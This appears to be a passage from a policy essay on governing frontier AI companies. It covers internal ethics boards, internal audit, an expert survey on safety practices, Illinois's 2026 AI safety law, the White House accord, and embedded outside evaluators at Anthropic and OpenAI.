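Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that an AI ethics board could act as an IRB that covers safety and ethics in general as well as the protection of research subjects. They doubt that an internal board could bind the company, because management or the directors can disband it, its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice, and making its decisions legally binding is very difficult, if not impossible. Google's transfer of its responsibility team to global affairs in 2026 shows how easily a company can also move the people who supply a committee's evidence.

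An external board can bind a company through a contract, but it cannot physically force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of refusing is liability for breach of contract. According to the paper, published in 2023, the only known ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance, so that the company cannot easily use money to influence decisions. A ruling on a deleted post costs Meta much less than a delay to its main product would, which probably explains why Meta was willing to give up that power. The paper predicts that few companies will go as far.

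Advisory boards without such a contract have fared badly. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders, a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. As in the India test, a product group went ahead without a committee that expected to have a say. Axon's reviewers could resign publicly, whereas an employee who publicly resigns from an internal committee may lose their job.

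Internal audit is meant to keep directors informed. In many large companies, the teams that run the business manage its risks, specialists check their work, and internal auditors check both and report to the directors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need such auditors because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and the companies do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. An auditor at OpenAI in 2022 could have compared the list of approved GPT-4 features with what the directors had heard, so Helen Toner would not have needed to ask for the paperwork herself. Schuett also warns that audits slow work down, that their value depends on the individual auditors, and that senior management can capture the function. If the chief executive controls the auditors' careers, the directors may be no better informed.

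*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) shows how much specialists supported such measures. The survey went to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what laboratories should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Average rating |
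|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| A risk committee of the board of directors | 1.4 |
| An internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treating updates like new models | 1.1 |
| Treating internal use like external release | 1.0 |

The average across all 50 statements was 1.39, so the experts supported nearly all of them. They were less enthusiastic about the last two practices, which concern cases that reviews triggered by new releases can miss. About 14% disagreed that laboratories should treat updates like new models. The experts might answer differently after the internal incidents of 2026.

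The survey offers little evidence about how strong a committee should be. Respondents could agree that a laboratory should have a risk committee without agreeing that the committee should be able to stop a launch, and the researchers suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement. They also chose the experts, about half of whom worked at AI laboratories. Respondents could suggest missing practices, and two independently proposed an internal review board.

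More recent work focuses on how companies should run these structures rather than whether they need them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how much technical information auditors need, whether a company should employ them or hire them from outside, and how often they can audit without causing too much friction. Employees are easier to trust with confidential information but harder to make independent. The paper leaves open how auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and directors should divide the work. Overlapping checks can weaken each other because, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it.

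### The case for committees inside the company, and against

Internal reviewers can talk to the engineers, see unreleased models and understand how the company works. They can also act quickly. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause worrying training runs within about an hour, a deadline no outside agency could meet without people on site. An internal committee can require a filter or a smaller launch without embarrassing anyone, and a product team may accept a condition in private that it would fight in public. Outsiders can't know how often this happens, so the companies may deserve more credit than the public record gives them, or much less.

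A written rule also gives people a specific violation to report when somebody breaks it. Because Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to review models jointly, an OpenAI employee could tell a director about "the breach", a chatbot test in India, and Daniel Kokotajlo could later disclose it.

The opposing argument is that a company will drop or reinterpret its own rule when the rule becomes expensive. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare self-regulation in AI to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The one confirmed breach gives this view some support, because the committee approved the test afterwards and nobody outside learned of it for well over a year.

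Outside enforcement has weaknesses too, since a regulator may know less about a model than its developers do and may learn of a problem too late. The IRB combines internal review with outside enforcement. People with local knowledge make the judgement, and the law prevents their superiors from ignoring it. An AI company's committee could keep its speed and access under a similar law. It would mainly lose the flexibility that lets a chief executive overrule it and makes its refusals unreliable.

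### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois has gone further than other American states towards outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A 2025 draft of California's law would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis from the California Assembly.

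The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must also assess whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for safety enough power, and could therefore examine how a body such as the SAG works in practice. The developer would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas outsiders now have to rely on the company's own description.

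The same text would let the state's attorney general seek a penalty when a developer does not follow its own safety framework, which would make a written review procedure enforceable. If a framework required a committee to approve every dangerous model and an executive skipped the committee, the company could be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

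A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. For example, OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that the SAG "may" review its safety decisions would be very hard to break. An auditor who checked only compliance would find nothing wrong with a framework that left every important choice to management, though one who properly assessed the company's internal controls might criticise it.

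The Senate's text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access whose main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A company could claim that a small test release falls under the exclusion. That claim looks weak when the users are members of the public who think they are using a search engine, but someone would have to test it in court. The law also mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so it would do little about a chatbot that only insults people.

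Its whistleblower rules also require the company to give employees who assess the most serious risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and to share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A quarterly report would be more dependable than the chance conversation in which Tasha McCauley learned of the India test, but it could easily arrive after the launch.

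The Senate's text gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to stop a dangerous release. Its closest thing to a licence is a requirement that large developers file a statement identifying themselves and pay a fee before they develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies promised four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*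 (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The committee of directors is the most useful part of the accord for release reviews, because it would receive reports from outside auditors as well as from staff. A chief executive who misdescribed a safety approval would be taking a bigger risk if the auditors were also reporting to the directors. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A determined committee could read that as permission to hold back a launch, but the sentence sets no deadline, so a company could release a model and fix its problems months later.

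Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method. Microsoft did not sign, so a model that passed through all four of OpenAI's layers could still reach the public through a partner that has made no such promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond the accord by inviting evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and cannot access users' data, legal matters or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in pre-agreed categories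 but cannot forbid publication.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators followed in November. According to thezvi, the company presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. This suggested to thezvi that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped the first agreements would be a step towards it.

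More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had already tried to set a minimum standard in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked for evaluators who control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company. It also asked companies to embed several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements. Financial independence may be the hardest condition to satisfy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay for the evaluators' work. An evaluator that depends on a few large AI companies for income has an obvious reason to avoid offending them.

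Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, told people they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, frightened engineers are less likely to tell evaluators about tests that nobody ran.

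Like the outsiders who once monitored DeepMind Health, the evaluators can publish what they find but cannot stop a product. Publication will matter more if it comes before a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". The accord's committee of directors could give them that weight, but a company would need a written rule that no covered model ships, through its own products or a partner's, until the committee has read the evaluators' report and approved the release, and that management cannot approve it instead. The accord does not call for such a rule.
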